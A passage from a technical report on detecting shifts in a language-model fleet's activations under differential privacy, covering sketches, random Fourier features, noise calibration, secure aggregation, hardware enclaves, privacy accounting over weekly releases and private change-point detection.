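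Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the shares of feature i in the two windows, and let xᵢ = ½(pᵢ − qᵢ), so that the distance is Σ|xᵢ|. A hash function turns the feature's name into a number uᵢ, uniform between 0 and 1, and the instance multiplies by the weight 1/uᵢ. For any threshold τ larger than |xᵢ|,

Pr[|xᵢ|/uᵢ ≥ τ] = |xᵢ|/τ,

because the condition is the same as uᵢ ≤ |xᵢ|/τ. The expected number of features that pass the threshold is therefore the distance divided by τ. Counting them and multiplying by τ gives an estimate that is right on average. Small differences seldom pass, but when one does it stands in for many others that did not.

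A single set of weights gives very little information. With a distance of 0.16 and τ = 5, a feature passes only about once in 31 attempts. With k = 10,000 independent sets, about 320 features pass, and the average estimate is typically off by about 0.009.

Sketching the data 10,000 times would be slow, but Cormode and Ting found a way to do it once. For each feature, the instance uses only the largest of the k weights, which it can draw directly as

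Wᵢ = 1/(1 − uᵢ^(1/k)).

It multiplies the count by a random weight Wᵢ and stores the result in a CountSketch. The random weights make a few entries much larger than the rest, and CountSketch estimates those entries well. The time to process a count no longer depends on k. In Cormode and Ting's tests, an older method that repeated the work k times was up to a thousand times slower, even for small k.

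The aggregator can then estimate the distance in two ways. The heavy-hitters estimator considers each feature whose weighted difference is at least τ and reconstructs how many of its k weights would have passed. With x̂ᵢ as the sketch's estimate of xᵢ, the feature contributes

(τ/k) · [1 + (k − 1)(Wᵢ|x̂ᵢ|/τ − 1)/(Wᵢ − 1)].

The first term in the brackets counts the largest weight, which has passed, and the second is the expected number of other weights that pass.

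The top-k estimator has no threshold. By the same formula, about k/2 of all the weighted differences should exceed twice the distance. The aggregator fills in the missing smaller weights at random, finds the value ranked k/2, and halves it to estimate the distance. Cormode and Ting average 100 values around that rank. With k = 10,000, this estimator depends on about 5,000 large values, while the other estimator depends on a few hundred, which explains why the top-k estimator is usually more accurate. Its sampling error alone is about 1.4% of the distance.

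For both estimators, sketch size grows roughly with the inverse cube of the relative error, so halving the error takes about eight times the space. At k = 10,000, the sketch takes up 160 KB. Three quarters of that is the CountSketch, and the rest is a list of the items with the largest weighted counts.

The aggregator can add the CountSketches from different instances together. It can't add the lists, so it has to collect the names on all of them and look each one up in the combined sketch. Secure aggregation hides each instance's numbers inside the sum, but the names need separate protection, for example through anonymous messages.

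### Noise and results

In Cormode and Ting's design, each participant adds noise to its counts before weighting and sketching them. Adding it afterwards would require far more noise, because one extra item would change the sketch by its weight, which usually exceeds 10,000 at k = 10,000. The participant adds noise only to items it has seen, then drops every count at or below a threshold that the noise alone cannot exceed. The list of possible items can therefore be unlimited.

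The threshold is a problem for rare patterns. In a first test at ε = 3, Cormode and Ting set it to 4. If each user counted once, a pattern that appears in only one or two users per instance would fall below that threshold in all 200 instances of the fleet and be missing from the total. Distributed noise avoids most of the accuracy loss.

The main tests compared ten pairs of distributions from four public datasets, with noise for ε = 3. The table shows half of them.

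| Comparison | True distance | Top-k error | Heavy-hitters error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive and negative | 0.137 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Film reviews, two halves | 0.038 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Tweets, positive and negative | 0.121 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Celebrity photos, old and young | 0.525 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Handwritten digits, odd and even | 0.509 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Across all ten comparisons, the top-k estimator's errors ranged from 0.001 to 0.013. Cormode and Ting write that it had the lowest error every time, but in their results the heavy-hitters estimator did better on two of the digit comparisons. An earlier type of sketch was off by 0.063 to 0.426. In the second row, two halves of the same collection are 0.038 apart, perhaps mostly by chance, so even with an accurate distance, an operator needs a threshold from past weeks or a permutation test to decide when to raise an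 alarm.

These results require a lot of data, because the noise does not grow with the counts. On 100,000 words from tweets, the noise hid the difference between the distributions. On a million words, the error was almost as large as the distance between them, and on ten million it was about a tenth of that distance.

A language model's features would easily supply ten million items. If 50 features are active per token, a conversation of 3,000 tokens produces 150,000 firings. But the guarantee in these tests covers the presence of a single item, such as a word or a firing. Multiplying ε = 3 by 150,000 gives ε = 450,000 for the conversation, which is effectively no protection. An instance could sample one firing per user, so that protecting one item would protect one user. The fleet would then produce only 200,000 items a week, fewer than the million at which noise nearly hid the shift in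 the tweets. Cormode and Ting used words, pixel brightness and colour values as data, and nobody appears to have repeated the tests on activations.

### Histograms for features, sketches for combinations

A sparse autoencoder's list of features is public and fixed, so there is much less need for a sketch. A plain histogram with one 32-bit counter for each of 65,000 features takes 260 KB, compared with 160 KB for the sketch, but it has no errors from shared bins, and an analyst can see which features changed. The aggregator already has all the feature names, and the instances can add noise to every counter, including the zeros, without a threshold. Cormode and Ting suggest that building the distributions directly may be better when there are few possible items.

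To protect users instead of individual firings, each instance can convert a user's firings into shares that add up to 1. Adding or removing a user then changes the fleet's total by 1, however much that person wrote. With ε = 3 and distributed Laplace noise, each counter in the fleet-wide total is off by a third of a user on average. Across 65,000 counters, these errors create an apparent distance of about 0.08 between two identical weeks. If each instance added enough noise to protect its own report, the apparent distance would exceed 1, the largest possible true distance. An operator can subtract the noise's expected effect or merge rare features into groups, but the noise still limits which changes are visible.

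Sketches become useful when the items being counted are combinations, such as pairs of features, or a feature paired with a language, a tool or a time of day. In the earlier two-coordinate example, only a count of feature pairs could reveal the change. A histogram of all pairs of 65,000 features would take over 8 gigabytes per instance, while the sketch stays at 160 KB.

The sketch solves the storage problem but not the privacy problem. A token with 50 active features produces 1,225 pairs. If a user's shares must still add up to 1, each pair's share is tiny, and the noise on individual counts hides it. An operator who can narrow the list to 300 features has only 44,850 pairs to count, so a histogram is again simpler.

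### Averages of random waves

Feature counts depend on having a good autoencoder. Random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht proposed in 2007, make it possible to sketch the distribution of the activations themselves. The instances use a shared seed to draw m random vectors ω₁, …, ω_m, whose entries are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/h. Each instance then replaces every pooled activation a with the 2m numbers

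φ(a) = (1/√m) · [cos(ω₁ᵀa), sin(ω₁ᵀa), …, cos(ω_mᵀa), sin(ω_mᵀa)].

The products ωⱼᵀa are a random projection, as before. Taking the cosine and sine is the extra step, and it makes the averages depend on the shape of the distribution as well as its mean. For two activations a and b,

φ(a) · φ(b) = (1/m) Σ cos(ωⱼᵀ(a − b)) ≈ exp(−‖a − b‖²/2h²),

which is the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth h. If z and z′ are the averages of φ over two windows, then

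MMD² ≈ ‖z − z′‖²,

where MMD is maximum mean discrepancy. This formula needs only one pass over the data, not a comparison of every pair of vectors. With m = 1,000, an instance performs about four million multiplications per user and sends 2,000 numbers. The sums from different instances add up exactly, because φ is nonlinear in each activation but the average is linear in the data.

Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, calculated the error for a single pair of vectors. For the Gaussian kernel, where k is the true similarity, the estimate has variance

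(1 − k²)²/(2m).

The typical error is therefore at most 1/√(2m), or 0.022 for m = 1,000, and halving it takes four times as many random vectors. A common alternative that uses only cosines with random offsets always has a larger variance. *Optimal Rates for Random Fourier Features* (2015) shows that the largest error over a region also shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, and that the number of random vectors needed grows only with the logarithm of the region's size.

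Most of the 0.022 error cancels when two windows are compared, because both use the same random vectors, so the sketches can still measure small shifts. Two identical windows always give a distance of exactly zero. In the earlier example with equal means and different covariances, the true MMD² was 0.036 for h = 1. A sketch with m = 100 would typically be off by about 0.006, and one with m = 1,000 by about 0.002. The bandwidth remains a difficulty, because all instances must agree on it beforehand, and nobody can recompute a sketch for another bandwidth without the original activations.

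### Adding noise to the averages

*Compressive Learning with Privacy Guarantees* (Chatalic, Schellekens and colleagues, 2021) states that such a sketch is not differentially private by itself, because the same data always produce the same sketch once the random vectors are drawn. The paper assumes that these vectors are public and that each user contributes one record, which fits a fleet that sends one pooled activation per user.

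The amount of noise is easy to set because cos² + sin² = 1, so every φ(a) has a length of exactly 1. One user changes the sum by exactly 1, whatever that person typed, and the instance doesn't have to shorten any vectors. Chatalic and colleagues add noise to the sum and, separately, to the number of users, since that number also reveals whether someone was present. *Sketching Datasets for Large-Scale Learning (long version)* (2020), a survey of the field, also describes adding calibrated noise. At ε = 1, δ = 1/200,000 and m = 1,000, Laplace noise, which allows δ = 0, has to be about 13 times as strong as Gaussian noise.

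Balog, Tolstikhin and Schölkopf (2017), in *Differentially Private Database Release via Kernel Mean Embeddings*, give the Gaussian noise for an average over N users, when the protected change is the replacement of one user's data with another's. Each number in the average receives noise with variance

8 ln(1.25/δ)/(N²ε²).

For the fleet's 200,000 users, with the same ε and δ, the noise in each number has a standard deviation of 0.00005. The noise vector for all 2,000 numbers has a length of about 0.002. Chance differences between two weeks of users produce an MMD of up to about 0.003, so the noise adds little. The example with different covariances has an MMD of 0.19, the square root of 0.036, and would be obvious.

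For one instance with 1,000 users, the noise has a length of 0.45 and hides a shift of that size. But if all 200 instances add this much noise to their own sketches, as in the setup that Chatalic and colleagues describe, the noise in the fleet's average is only about 0.03. A shift of 0.19 common to the whole fleet would still be visible, even without a secure protocol. Noise affects the Fourier sketch less than a histogram of 65,000 features because the sketch contains far fewer numbers, but the sketch does not show which kind of use has changed.

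Using more random vectors makes the estimate of MMD more accurate but also makes the noise vector longer. Balog and colleagues prove that, when the number of vectors balances these two effects, the error in representing a distribution shrinks as N^(−1/3), compared with N^(−1/2) without privacy. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many users instead of four. Once the noisy average is public, anyone can run further tests on it without weakening the privacy guarantee, but publishing a new average every week does weaken it.

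Neither group tested this method on language-model activations or measured how often it detects a shift. Chatalic and colleagues used their sketches for clustering, fitting Gaussian mixtures and principal component analysis, and Balog and colleagues illustrated their method on artificial data with two or five dimensions. The calculations above follow from the formulas, but the MMD of real activation shifts is unknown.

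### Sketches without added noise

Two papers from 2019 proposed that the noise is unnecessary because the sketch itself hides enough. *Enhancing the Privacy of Federated Learning with Sketching* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents this idea as two conjectures about parties that train a model together. The first is that if the list of numbers is much longer than the sketch, changing one entry makes no noticeable difference to any bin. The second is that with shorter lists the sketch loses differential privacy but still prevents an observer from reconstructing the original entries. In this design, users keep their hash functions secret.

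Li and colleagues then offered a proof of differential privacy for CountSketch. They reason that the other entries in a bin act as noise for any one entry. For a list of n numbers and a sketch with t rows of k bins, they claim that

ε = t · ln(1 + βα²k(k − 1)(1 + ln(n − k))/(σ²(n − 2))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the entries, α is a limit on their size, and β is a constant large enough to satisfy a further condition. The theorem assumes that all entries are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution. In a footnote, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of local privacy is weaker than the standard one and that the proof has problems.

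Even if the theorem were correct, it would hardly apply to a monitor. With 65,000 entries and α = 3σ, its condition allows at most 17 bins per row, whereas Cormode and Ting use thousands. At 17 bins, ε is already about 2.4 for every row. Li and colleagues report that their method produced models up to 50 percentage points more accurate than those from a method with added noise at the same ε. But their values of ε come from the disputed theorem, so the comparison does not show that the two methods were equally private.

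Feature counts also violate the theorem's assumption about the data, since most features fire rarely or never. If an instance's list contains only zeros, so does its sketch, whatever the hash functions. If one user then makes one feature fire once, every row of the sketch has a nonzero bin. An observer can tell the two cases apart with certainty, so no finite ε bounds the privacy loss, even if the hash functions stay secret.

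If the hash functions are public, an observer can also isolate one user's counts by subtraction, as with any other sum. Cormode and Ting cite proofs that sketches for other statistics provide some privacy when the hash functions are secret, but they add noise because their participants have to share the functions. The 200 instances in the fleet also have to share them.

Keeping a sketch's randomness secret may still reduce the noise the sketch needs. *Private Sparse Sketches for Linear Regression* (2025) reports that this secrecy can make the results substantially more accurate, depending on how the sketch is built. It lists tighter privacy accounting as an open problem.

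## Noise, secure aggregation and repeated reporting

Whether an instance uses projected activations, Fourier sketches or feature histograms, it sums vectors over its users and sends the result to the aggregator. How well noise protects a user in that sum depends on how much the user can change the sum, who adds the noise, who sees the reports before the noise is added, and how many sums the operator releases about the same people.

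### Clipping

In the fleet of 200 instances, suppose that each user's report is a projected activation z of 256 numbers. The instance clips it to a length of at most C:

clip(z) = z · min(1, C/‖z‖).

Clipping shrinks any vector longer than C to length C, keeping its direction, and leaves shorter vectors unchanged. Adding or removing a user then moves the sum by at most C, whatever that person typed. Without this limit, no fixed amount of noise would be enough to hide one user's contribution, because a single extreme vector could move the sum by any distance.

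Clipping biases the average because it shrinks only the long vectors. Suppose 1% of users have vectors of length 3 that all point in a new direction. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, they contribute 0.01 to the average instead of 0.03, and adding more users does not reduce the error. If the length of their vectors grows from 3 to 6, the clipped average stays the same. A larger C reduces the bias but increases the noise in proportion.

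*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a production system at Google sets such limits when the analyst cannot look at the data. The system privately estimates the 83rd percentile of the quantity to be limited from a random sample of the uploads, then uses that estimate as the limit for the remaining uploads. No upload is used in both steps, so the two privacy losses do not add together.

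An exact percentile would leak information about individual uploads. Suppose Alice's upload counts towards either one category or two, and the second is embarrassing. An attacker mixes her encrypted upload with 82 fabricated ones that have one category and 17 that have two. The 83rd percentile is then the number of categories in Alice's upload. Even if the system keeps the limit secret, the attacker can estimate it from the amount of noise in the result. An operator who set C from the exact lengths of users' activations would create the same weakness.

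### Users with many conversations

If an instance clips each conversation to length 1 and adds them up, a user with 50 conversations can move the sum by 50, so the noise has to be 50 times as strong as it would for one conversation per user. Averaging each user's conversations before clipping brings the limit back to 1, but one unusual conversation out of 50 then has only a fiftieth of its original weight. The instance can instead pick five of the user's 50 conversations at random. The unusual one then keeps its full weight if selected, but it has only a 10% chance of selection, and the noise has to be five times as strong.

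Someone also has to enforce the limit over time. As of October 2025, the system that Cheu and colleagues describe protected each upload separately, so a customer who wanted to protect a user's whole week of data had to limit each device to one upload a week. They planned to put an identifier inside the encrypted upload so the system could group one person's data before clipping.

### The Gaussian mechanism

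Let f(D) be the sum of the clipped vectors in dataset D. Its sensitivity Δ is the largest possible distance ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖ between the sums of two datasets that differ in one user. The Gaussian mechanism releases

M(D) = f(D) + N(0, σ²I),

which means that every entry receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For ε below 1, the standard formula

σ = Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

is enough for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. With Δ = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, σ is about 10.6. In an average over the fleet's 200,000 users, that is noise of about 0.00005 in each number.

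The distribution of the privacy loss explains both why this works and how privacy weakens over time. The privacy loss of a release is the logarithm of how much more likely the observed result is with a user's data than without it. Under Gaussian noise, the loss is normally distributed with mean Δ²/(2σ²), here 0.0045, and standard deviation Δ/σ, here 0.094. A loss above 0.5 would be more than five standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of less than one in ten million.

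### Who adds the noise

The amount of noise in the result depends on where the noise is added. For this comparison, the noise must hide the replacement of one user's vector with another's, since sending a report already reveals that a user took part. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition, because an attacker who supplies the other inputs already knows who is in the data. A replacement can change the sum by 2, so σ doubles to 21.2. The table uses the same ε and δ as before.

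| Who adds the noise | Noise per number in the fleet's sum | Length of the noise vector in the fleet's average | Whom users have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user | 9,480 | 0.76 | Their own device |
| Each instance | 300 | 0.024 | Their instance |
| All instances jointly, with secure aggregation | 21.2 | 0.0017 | Their instance, and enough others not to collude |
| The aggregator | 21.2 | 0.0017 | Their instance and the aggregator |

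The total noise from separate sources grows with the square root of their number, so 200,000 noisy users produce much more of it than 200 noisy instances. Adding noise at each user makes sense mainly when the model runs on the user's device, because a server that runs the model has access to the text anyway. Bell-Clark and colleagues note that secure aggregation can match the accuracy of a trusted aggregator for sums but not for some harder problems.

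With joint noise, colluding instances can subtract their own shares, so the others have to add more. Heikkilä and colleagues show that, with N participants of whom T collude, each should add noise with variance

σᵢ² ≥ σ²/(N − T − 1).

For 200 instances and 50 colluders, the total noise is 16% stronger than a trusted aggregator would need. If more than 50 collude, the guarantee weakens gradually. When an instance fails to report, its share of the noise is also missing, so the operator should set N to the smallest number of reports it would accept.

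### Secure aggregation with three instances

Joint noise protects users only if nobody sees the individual reports, because each one contains very little noise. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard protocol for hiding individual reports. The protocol uses whole numbers from 0 to R − 1, and sums that reach R wrap around to 0.

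Suppose that instances A, B and C hold 0.31, −0.12 and 0.25, which add up to 0.44. With two decimal places and R = 1,000, they convert these to 31, 988 (for −12) and 25. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 412 for A and B, 705 for A and C, and 268 for B and C. One member adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it.

| Instance | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
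| A | 31 + 412 + 705 | 148 |
| B | 988 − 412 + 268 | 844 |
| C | 25 − 705 − 268 | 52 |

The aggregator adds the three numbers and gets 1,044, which is 44 modulo 1,000 and represents 0.44. To anyone who doesn't know the masks, each number sent looks like a random draw from 0 to 999. For long vectors, each pair agrees only on a short seed and expands it into one mask per entry.

If B fails before sending anything, the aggregator has 148 + 52 = 200, which includes 412 − 268 = 144 in masks that B's message would have cancelled. For this case, every instance splits its secret key into shares at the start and gives them to the others. Any t shares reveal the key, while fewer than t reveal nothing about it. With t = 2, A and C send the aggregator their shares of B's key, and the aggregator uses the key to compute B's masks and subtracts 144. The result, 56, is the sum of A's 31 and C's 25.

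But B's message may only have been late. If 844 arrives after the aggregator has recovered B's masks, the aggregator can compute 844 + 412 − 268 = 988 and read B's report. Each instance therefore adds another mask of its own, say 333 for B, and distributes shares of that mask as well. The others hand over their shares of an instance's key if it dropped out, or their shares of its own mask if it reported, but never both. B's late message is now 177, and removing the pairwise masks leaves 321, which still hides the report.

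R has to be large enough to hold the sum, or the result wraps around. In the example, a true sum of 5.20 would come out as −4.80. In the fleet, each entry of the sum lies between −200,000 and 200,000, so steps of 0.001 require an R of about 400 million, which fits in 32 bits with room for noise. Rounding also lets one user move a sum with 256 entries by up to 1.016 instead of 1, so σ has to rise accordingly. The noise must also be a whole number of steps, and Cormode and Ting list several suitable distributions, including a discrete version of the Gaussian.

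Bonawitz and colleagues prove that an aggregator colluding with fewer than t participants learns only those participants' inputs and the sum of everyone else's. If A colludes with the aggregator in the example, they learn that B and C add up to 0.13. In a fleet with t = 101, an aggregator with 100 accomplices learns the sum of the other 100 reports. With 101 accomplices, it can reconstruct every remaining instance's key and mask and read the other 99 reports individually, each protected only by its own small share of the noise.

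A dishonest aggregator could also tell some instances that B dropped out and others that B reported, and so collect both kinds of shares. In a stronger version of the protocol, the participants sign the list of survivors before they reveal any shares, and registered keys stop the aggregator from inventing participants. Later designs reduce the number of messages. *DisAgg* (2026) describes two of them, Flamingo and Willow, in which a small committee helps the aggregator unmask the sum.

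### What the sum still reveals

Secure aggregation protects individual reports but does not limit what someone can learn from their sum. Suppose that deployments A, B and C each have a value that stays constant for three weeks, and a different deployment is offline each week. The aggregator receives A + B = 19, A + C = 56 and B + C = 13, so it can compute A's report as (19 + 56 − 13)/2 = 31, even though the protocol worked correctly every week.

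Real reports vary from week to week, but similar attacks have worked on parties that train a model together. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) recovers individual updates from repeated sums, using records of how often each user took part to work out who was in each round. In *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) applied simple linear models to sums from changing groups to infer, for instance, whether one client's data contained a particular record. They conclude that secure aggregation gives very limited privacy in practice.

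One release may be enough to test whether someone's data was included. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes such a test in a setting where institutions jointly compute the main directions of variation in their donors' data. The attacker measures how much of a donor's record those directions fail to reproduce, which tends to be less for donors whose data was included. A fleet that released the main directions of its users' activations would be vulnerable to the same test. Adding noise to the released result limits all of these attacks, whether or not the operator also uses secure aggregation.

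### Hardware enclaves

The operator's own servers can add the noise inside an enclave, a sealed part of a processor, without the operator seeing the data. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and can prove to outsiders which program is running, which is called attestation. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes this as moving trust from the operator to the hardware and to code that anyone can audit.

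In Google's system, as Cheu and colleagues describe it, a device encrypts its upload and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process the data and the permitted ε and δ. A key service, which runs in enclaves, releases the decryption key only to those programs. The device uploads only if both the policy and the key service's software appear in a public log. Several enclaves then each sum part of the data, and a final enclave combines these sums and adds the noise.

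The system is in production and has, for example, counted the topics of transcripts in Google's Recorder app, but none of its published uses involves activations. According to slides that USENIX published in June 2026, the system was then limited to ordinary processors, a small language model (Gemma 3 4B) for sorting texts, and about 100,000 inputs per batch. A monitor of pooled activations would probably not reach these limits, because adding up 200,000 short vectors takes much less computation than running a language model on that many texts.

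*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the system to training models for Google's Android keyboard. If an enclave crashes and releases the same sum again with fresh noise, an observer can average the two versions to remove some of the noise. Any weekly monitor would share this risk. The paper addresses it by having the key service record the earliest point from which a program may restart. In its example, a program that releases a result every ten rounds and fails in round 206 may resume from its saved state after any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier.

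Enclaves can leak through side channels, such as the length or timing of encrypted messages. Bell-Clark and colleagues describe an insider who fabricates every upload except one. In an early version of the software, the enclave's next encrypted message was 190 bytes long if the one real user belonged to a category already present, and 217 bytes if the category was new. To prevent this, the code now pads messages by a differentially private random length. They propose a similar remedy for memory use, but leaks through timing and memory-access patterns remain open problems. Lists of sparse features vary in length and would need padding, but projected activations always contain the same number of entries, so message length would reveal nothing about them.

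Users of such a system must trust that the chip maker does not collude with the operator, that attackers find no usable side channel, and that someone competent reads the published code. Cheu and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify whether the operator deletes old uploads on time. Heikkilä and colleagues use enclaves only as an additional layer, because researchers have repeatedly broken into them.

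*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) combines the two approaches. Each device sends a single encrypted message, and enclaves add up the messages without decrypting them. Small committees of devices then help decrypt only the total, which already includes noise. If the enclave fails, the encryption still protects each report as long as the committee members do not collude. Google plans to use the method to evaluate safety classifiers on Android phones, and Gascón and Raykova name model drift as one of the questions it should help answer.

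### A monitor split among several parties

Another option is to divide the aggregator among several computers. Suppose an instance has to report the number 200 to three monitoring computers run by different organisations. It splits the number into 77, 190 and 189, which add up to 456, or 200 if counting returns to 0 at 256. It draws two of the numbers at random and chooses the third to make the total right, so any two of them reveal nothing about the original number. Each computer adds the numbers it receives from many instances, and only the three totals together reveal the sum of the reports. Heikkilä and colleagues use this method when there are too many participants for pairwise masks. It is safe as long as at least one computer does not collude with the others.

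*Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that computes more than sums. It keeps a running state that no single computer can read, updates it with each report, and checks it against a rule. Each step reveals one bit, which indicates whether the system broke the rule. The computers must communicate to multiply or compare values, but not to add them.

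The theory requires only one honest computer. The experiments split numbers differently, among three computers, and assume that no two of them pool what they know, so in practice users have to trust two of the three. Both versions assume that even dishonest computers follow the protocol and only try to learn more from what they receive.

In one experiment that resembles a shift test, the monitor tracked a position in up to 1,024 dimensions and checked whether it stayed within a certain distance of the start. Each step took 0.07 seconds with 256 dimensions and 0.18 seconds with 1,024. A weekly check of whether the fleet's average activation has moved too far would use a similar calculation, so speed should not be an obstacle.

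However, the alarm bit is exact, so it is not differentially private. An attacker who controls the other reports could arrange them so that one user's vector decides whether the alarm sounds. To prevent this, the computers would have to add noise before comparing the result with the threshold.

### A year of weekly releases

An operator who monitors a fleet publishes a new result every week about many of the same people. By simple addition, 52 releases at ε = 0.5 give a total of

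52 × 0.5 = 26.

The values of δ also add up, from one in a million to 52 in a million. A total ε of 26 is almost meaningless as a guarantee, since it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 200 billion.

Simple addition assumes that every week turns out as badly as possible for the user. With Gaussian noise, the privacy losses of different weeks are independent draws from a bell curve, and large ones rarely coincide. Their mean grows with the number of weeks, but their standard deviation grows only with its square root. Concentrated differential privacy, in the form that Bun and Steinke published in 2016, measures each release by

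ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).

These values add up exactly, and a total of ρ implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

For the weekly release, σ = 10.6 gives ρ = 0.00445. Over 52 weeks the total is 0.2315, and with δ still at one in a million,

ε = 0.2315 + 2√(0.2315 × 13.82) ≈ 3.8.

| Weeks | ε by simple addition | ε by concentrated accounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
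| 13 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 52 | 26 | 3.8 |
| 104 | 52 | 5.5 |

Both columns use the same noise and differ only in the analysis. An exact calculation for Gaussian noise lowers the total ε for 52 weeks from 3.8 to about 3.2. Even an ε of 3.8 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 45. To keep the total for the year at ε = 1, the operator would have to raise σ from 10.6 to about 38.6.

These totals apply to a user who contributes every week. If each instance includes a user in at most 13 weeks of the year, that user's total is 1.8. The limit has to apply to each user as well as to each upload. The key service that Cheu and colleagues describe counts how often each upload contributes to a result, which does not bound the privacy loss of someone who sends a new upload every week.

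### Running totals

Some tests use running totals, such as the number of times a feature has fired since the last model update. An analyst can compute these by adding up the published weekly sums, but the noise in the total grows with each week added. After 52 weeks, it is √52 (about 7.2) times as large as in one week.

In 2010, Dwork, Naor and colleagues (*Differential Privacy under Continual Observation*) and Chan, Shi and Song (*Private and Continual Release of Statistics*) proposed a tree of partial sums. The operator adds separate noise to the total for each week and for each block of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 weeks. The running total after 52 weeks is then the sum of three noisy totals, for weeks 1–32, 33–48 and 49–52. A user who appears in one week affects up to six totals, so each total needs √6 times the noise that a single week's total would need if released on its own. The running total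 has √3 × √6, or about 4.2, times that noise.

The gain is modest for a year of weekly reports but large for more frequent ones. With the tree, the noise in the running total after a year of hourly reports would be about 8 times that of one hour, compared with 94 times without it. But comparisons between single weeks become less accurate, because each week's number has more noise.

The tree's accuracy also depends on users appearing rarely. A user who contributes every week changes a 32-week block by up to 32. If every block gets the same amount of noise, and enough to protect such users, the tree's total after 52 weeks is about 1.7 times as noisy as the sum of weekly releases. Newer methods choose noise that partly cancels between releases and adapt it to how often users appear. Daly and colleagues use such a method to train keyboard models. Their enclaves collect all the uploads before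 training begins, so the program can reduce the noise needed by spreading each device's contributions as far apart as possible.

### Private change-point detection

An operator may not need a new number every week, but only to know whether and when something changed. Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Change-Point Detection*, designed a method that releases only that. It assumes that the data x₁, …, xₙ follow a known distribution P₀ before the change and another known distribution P₁ afterwards. For each possible change point k, it computes

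ℓ(k) = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ ln(P₁(xᵢ)/P₀(xᵢ)),

which is largest, on average, at the true change point. The method adds Laplace noise of scale A/ε to every ℓ(k) and releases only the k with the highest noisy value. A is the difference between the largest and smallest values that the logarithm can take, so it limits how far one person's data can move any ℓ(k). The loss is ε no matter how many possible change points the method compares.

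If each xᵢ records whether a user shows the pattern of use that doubles from one user in a thousand to two, A is about 0.69, and at ε = 0.5 the noise has a scale of 1.4. After the change, one week of the fleet's 200,000 users adds about 77 to ℓ at the true change point, far more than the noise, while one instance's 1,000 users add only about 0.4.

For live monitoring, Cummings and colleagues compute the largest ℓ(k) over a sliding window and compare it with a threshold. They add noise to both the statistic and the threshold, and release only the first alarm. The method then uses the rest of its privacy budget to estimate when the change happened. The alarm step relies on an older algorithm called AboveThreshold, whose total privacy loss does not depend on how many comparisons stay below the threshold. A fleet could therefore run for months without an alarm and lose only as much privacy as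 it would from a single release, provided that each user contributes only once. After an alarm, the operator must restart with a new budget.

Bell-Clark and colleagues use the same algorithm to hide when an enclave requests more memory. They also show that the algorithm needs half as much noise per comparison if one person's data cannot raise some statistics while lowering others.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Privately Detecting Changes in Unknown Distributions* (Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues, 2020) compares the ranks of values before and after each possible change point, so the operator doesn't need to know either distribution. *Single and Multiple Change-Point Detection with Differential Privacy* (Zhang, Krehbiel and colleagues, 2021) handles several changes in one record. *Locally Private Online Change Point Detection* (Berrett and Yu, 2021) lets each person add noise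 before sending anything, and calculates how much this delays detection.

None of these papers tests its method on activations. The rank-based method needs data that can be ordered, and the original method needs to know both distributions, which nobody knows for vectors of 4,096 entries. An operator could apply either method to a single probe's score or to how often one feature fires, but would have to choose the probe or feature before the change.

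## How small a shift can be detected at a given level of privacy

Once an operator has fixed ε, δ and who adds the noise, the size of the smallest detectable shift depends mostly on how many users a report covers and how many numbers it contains. At ε = 0.5, an instance with 1,000 users will usually miss a moderate shift if it publishes a noisy average of 4,096 entries, but will almost always catch it if it publishes one well-chosen number. The fleet figures in this section are calculated, because nobody appears to have measured them on activations.

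### One instance in one week

Suppose that an instance's average pooled activation shifts by 0.05, which happens if 5% of its users move a distance of 1 in the same direction. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- Each user contributes one vector, clipped to length 1 after any projection.
- The guarantee covers adding or removing one user, with ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million.
- The instance divides the noisy sum by a fixed 1,000.
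- The operator knows the reference average exactly, at no cost in privacy.

The standard Gaussian formula gives σ = 10.6 for the sum, so each number in the average has noise of standard deviation s = 0.0106. Across k numbers, the noise has a length of about s√k. An operator who doesn't know the direction of the shift can test the squared length of the difference from the reference. Noise alone makes this ks² on average, with a standard deviation of s²√(2k). A shift of length m adds m², so it stands

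m² / (s²√(2k))

standard deviations above the noise. Along a single known direction, the figure is m/s. The last column of the table gives the chance of detection when the test raises false alarms 5% of the time.

| Numbers published | Length of the noise | Shift, in standard deviations | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 8% |
| 256, after projection | 0.17 | 1.0 | 25% |
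| 1, along a probe | 0.011 | 4.7 | 99.9% |

The last row assumes that the shift lies entirely along the probe's direction. If the shift is at 60 degrees to the probe, its component along the probe is half as large, and 4.7 falls to 2.4. A shift in a random direction would have a component of about 0.0008 along the probe, far too small to detect.

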